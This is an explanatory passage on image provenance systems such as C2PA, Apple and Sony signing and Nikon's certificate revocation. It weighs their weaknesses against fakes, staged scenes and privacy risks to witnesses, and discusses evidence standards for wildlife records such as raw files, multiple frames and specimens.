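Sony's cameras try to detect photographs of screens by checking whether the subject is three-dimensional. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't say whether its fraud checks look for them, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem. According to *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a naturalist who has curated Surrey's records on iNaturalist since 2019 has seen only a few that were clearly photographs of screens. That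 is weak reassurance, because iNaturalist ignores signatures, so forgers have had no reason to photograph screens, and a careful attempt might not be obvious.

Sony's check can't expose a staged scene, because a stuffed bird on a branch is three-dimensional, as are Russian soldiers raising a flag in a village they don't hold. One forum participant recalls the botanist in the book *A Rum Affair*, who planted rare plants on a Scottish island in the 1940s to support his theories. A signed photograph of those plants would have been genuine, and would probably have made his false claim more convincing.

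The place and time of a recording need separate proof. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a signed Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. The phone leaves the location outside the signed part of the file so that people can remove it for privacy. Signing the location would prevent later changes but wouldn't help if the phone had received a false satellite signal. Apple's system doesn't depend on location.

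Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed file, and C2PA tools displayed the new date without a warning. Apple handles time better. An iPhone collects a signed timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and includes the latest one in the reference image. The phone requests another timestamp after it takes the picture, so the picture must have been taken between the two times.

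If a birder's phone loses its connection at 8 am, and the birder takes a photograph at noon and reconnects at 6 pm, the photograph can be dated only to that ten-hour interval. That is precise enough for most bird records. It would also expose an old war photograph that someone reposts as new, unless the forger had displayed it on a screen and photographed it again.

### When a signature can't be trusted

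In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. On 4 September it confirmed a fault in the system and then suspended the service. Adam Horshack, who reported the problem, had got the camera to sign an AI-generated image. That autumn Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued, so even honest photographers could no longer use their credentials as proof, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

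The revocation didn't stop the fake from passing verification. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's images failed only when he forced the tools to check. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's tool still showed the signature as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

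C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy, because asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal that someone is examining a particular picture. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting tools download a whole list of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less.

In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) showed that forgers can also get valid credentials from compromised Android phones. Such failures are more dangerous than photographs of screens because a forger who controls the signing process can sign thousands of files automatically, which takes much less work than photographing a thousand screens.

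Protecting photographers' privacy can make it harder to revoke trust in a single camera that has been tampered with. If 10,000 cameras share one certificate, nobody can use it to link a photograph to a particular camera, but revoking it because of one camera also discredits the other 9,999. Giving each camera its own certificate solves that problem but lets outsiders connect all of one person's pictures. Apple says it can revoke fraudulent images without identifying the photographer, and that outsiders can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. Users have to trust Apple to run the system as described.

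Signed records can also fail verification without any attack. Arizona's Secretary of State signed an image in a trial of C2PA. It passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. That would be a serious problem for a bird archive or a war crimes case, where people may need to check the evidence decades later.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. The January 2026 version of the standard includes some of their suggestions, but they say the April version addresses none of their remaining concerns.

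### What happens to unsigned pictures

In the earlier rare-bird example, anyone could fake a photograph, and a stranger's photograph left the reviewer about 5% sure that the bird was real. Now suppose that one fake in 1,000 carries a valid record. The value of having a record, and the harm from lacking one, then depend on what share of genuine photographs carry one.

| Genuine photographs with a record | Belief if the photograph has one | Belief if it doesn't |
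|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 4% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.5% |

Once most genuine photographs have a provenance record, a missing record becomes evidence of fakery, and an honest birder with an old camera loses credibility without doing anything differently. The Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* says that a missing record may raise concern as provenance tools spread. One forum participant argued that a picture without a record has less proof but is no worse off than today, which is nearly true only while records are rare.

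The records also lose their value if forgers learn to get them. If only a tenth of genuine photographs carried a record and a tenth of fakes did too, having one would not be evidence that a photograph was genuine or fake.

A community could give credit for a valid record without penalising anyone for a missing one. That protects honest people but also lets a forger remove the record and claim that their phone was too old to create one. A reviewer can reasonably believe that explanation from a birder whose photographs have come from the same camera for ten years. A first-time witness in a war has no such history, so knowing the source still matters. Investigators at WITNESS, writing for the Reuters Institute, warn that AI-driven verification may raise the burden of proof and further marginalise the communities closest to harm.

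For archives that predate signing, proof of age can partly substitute for a signature. A photograph that a library can prove it has held since 2015 can't have come from a modern image generator. C2PA's guidance explains how to attach records to existing media. Such a record can't prove who took an old photograph, but an archive that signs its collection now can later show that the files existed before the next generation of fakes.

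### Witnesses who need to stay anonymous

Provenance data can endanger the person who made a recording. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, explores seven ways provenance systems could expose people or help others track them. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes one of them, in which a woman enters her name, email address and country when she installs production software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened.

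C2PA doesn't require anyone to include a name. It also lets an editor remove a statement, such as the location, without breaking the original signature, because the signature covers a hash of the statement and the hash can remain in the file. The editor records the removal in the next entry. But investigators often need the location to check the picture. A witness could publish the redacted version and send the full one to an investigator they trust, but this protects the witness only if the investigator keeps the full version safe.

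In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The photographer wants to prove a connection to the agency, but the agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, in case a government demands the name. Paquin describes ways of signing that range from a pseudonym to full anonymity. These could help people who have an organisation to vouch for them, but a bystander would not have one.

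Apple's system keeps the photographer's name out of the reference image. But if a witness blurs a protester's face in the ordinary photograph, the reference image still shows it, so proving that the picture is genuine would mean revealing the face. Sony says its system can share a picture's editing history without revealing the original, which would suit this witness better. Neither system helps if guards at a checkpoint search the witness's phone and find the picture.

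### Original files, extra frames and specimens

Communities can also ask for evidence that requires no new hardware. *Revisiting the debate* (Campos, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) recommends collecting precise coordinates, the date and time, the original raw file and notes on the animal's behaviour, and sometimes contacting the photographer.

In one survey, 621 people from universities and the general public rated nine AI-generated pictures of animals. Six pictures averaged about 4 out of 5, where 4 meant "real but highly modified", and 82% of people rated an invented striped leopard as real. These ratings are weak evidence about expert reviewers, but they support asking for more than an attractive picture.

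A raw file contains the sensor's data before the camera turns it into an ordinary picture. Image generators don't normally produce raw files, so asking for one creates extra work for a forger. But this requirement excludes people whose phones save only finished pictures, and a forger can still get a raw file by photographing a fake image on a screen. Ordinary metadata is much weaker evidence because anyone can edit it.

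Asking for several frames adds almost no work for most birders, since they often take a dozen pictures of a rare gull anyway. The pose should change between frames, while a worn feather and the background should stay consistent. A dozen generated images would cost about 36 cents, so the forger's main problem is keeping them consistent, and cheap video generators are already making that easier. Asking for several frames may stop careless forgers for a while, but not having them shouldn't count against a birder who saw the bird for two seconds.

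A sound recording can reveal features that a photograph misses. eBird accepts recordings but rejects any noise reduction, because it can remove the details that identify a call. Forgers can also copy or generate sounds, and even genuine recordings can mislead experts. In 2013 ornithologists described a new species of owl from Oman using calls and photographs, without keeping a specimen. In 2015 another team compared museum birds and found that the Omani owl closely resembled the original specimen of Hume's Owl, a species named in 1878. DNA later confirmed that the two were the same species.

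Later researchers can re-examine a physical specimen with better tools. Campos and colleagues recount a dispute from 2014, when Minteer and colleagues argued that photographs, sound recordings and harmless samples could replace killing animals, particularly rare ones. Krell and Wheeler replied that naming a new species without keeping a specimen, when preserving one was possible, "borders on taxonomic malpractice". Their argument is strongest for new species, and few birders would accept killing a lost warbler to prove that it had reached Ohio.

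Specimens can be fraudulent too. In the early 1700s a London collector received a yellow butterfly with blue moons on its wings, and Carl Linnaeus later accepted it as a species. The Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius examined the specimen and found that somebody had painted the moons on a common brimstone, as Ryan recounts. False labels like Meinertzhagen's are harder to disprove, and DNA doesn't settle where an animal came from. One iNaturalist user recalls surprising records that sequencing seemed to confirm until someone discovered a mix-up.

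In 2020 someone posted a photograph of what looked like a goblin shark, a rare deep-sea species, on a beach in Greece. Two years later, scientists published it as a new record for the Mediterranean without having a specimen. Specialists objected to its gills, missing teeth and proportions, and the scientists suggested that it was an embryo before retracting the record. Some critics suspected a plastic toy. If they were right, a camera's signature would not have exposed the mistake, but handling the object would have.

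### Should naturalists adopt provenance records?

Lees and colleagues want wildlife platforms to authenticate images and verify metadata, according to The Next Web. Users on iNaturalist's forum are less sure that this is worth the effort. Some point out that people could always invent locations but rarely had much reason to. One suggested allowing edits only in iNaturalist's own editor, which would display every change. Another asked how the site could enforce that rule or handle the extra work. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a participant argued that dates and locations can be false anyway, so similar observations from other people offer better protection.

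Privacy is another reason for caution, because many sites delete metadata to protect the people who upload photographs. iNaturalist could reduce the conflict between privacy and authentication by checking the metadata when a photograph arrives, saving the result and deleting the metadata.

Such a check might be most useful against honest mistakes. Forum participants say that the major image generators label their output as AI-made in its C2PA data. A forger can remove the label by taking a screenshot, but a birder who innocently asked a chatbot to improve a blurred photo of an oriole has no reason to. The site could detect the label during upload and ask for the original photograph instead. Lees told Ryan that such edits are probably much more common than attempts to submit fully generated pictures as real records. Even Samsung's decision to sign only AI-made and AI-edited pictures would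 help catch these edits.
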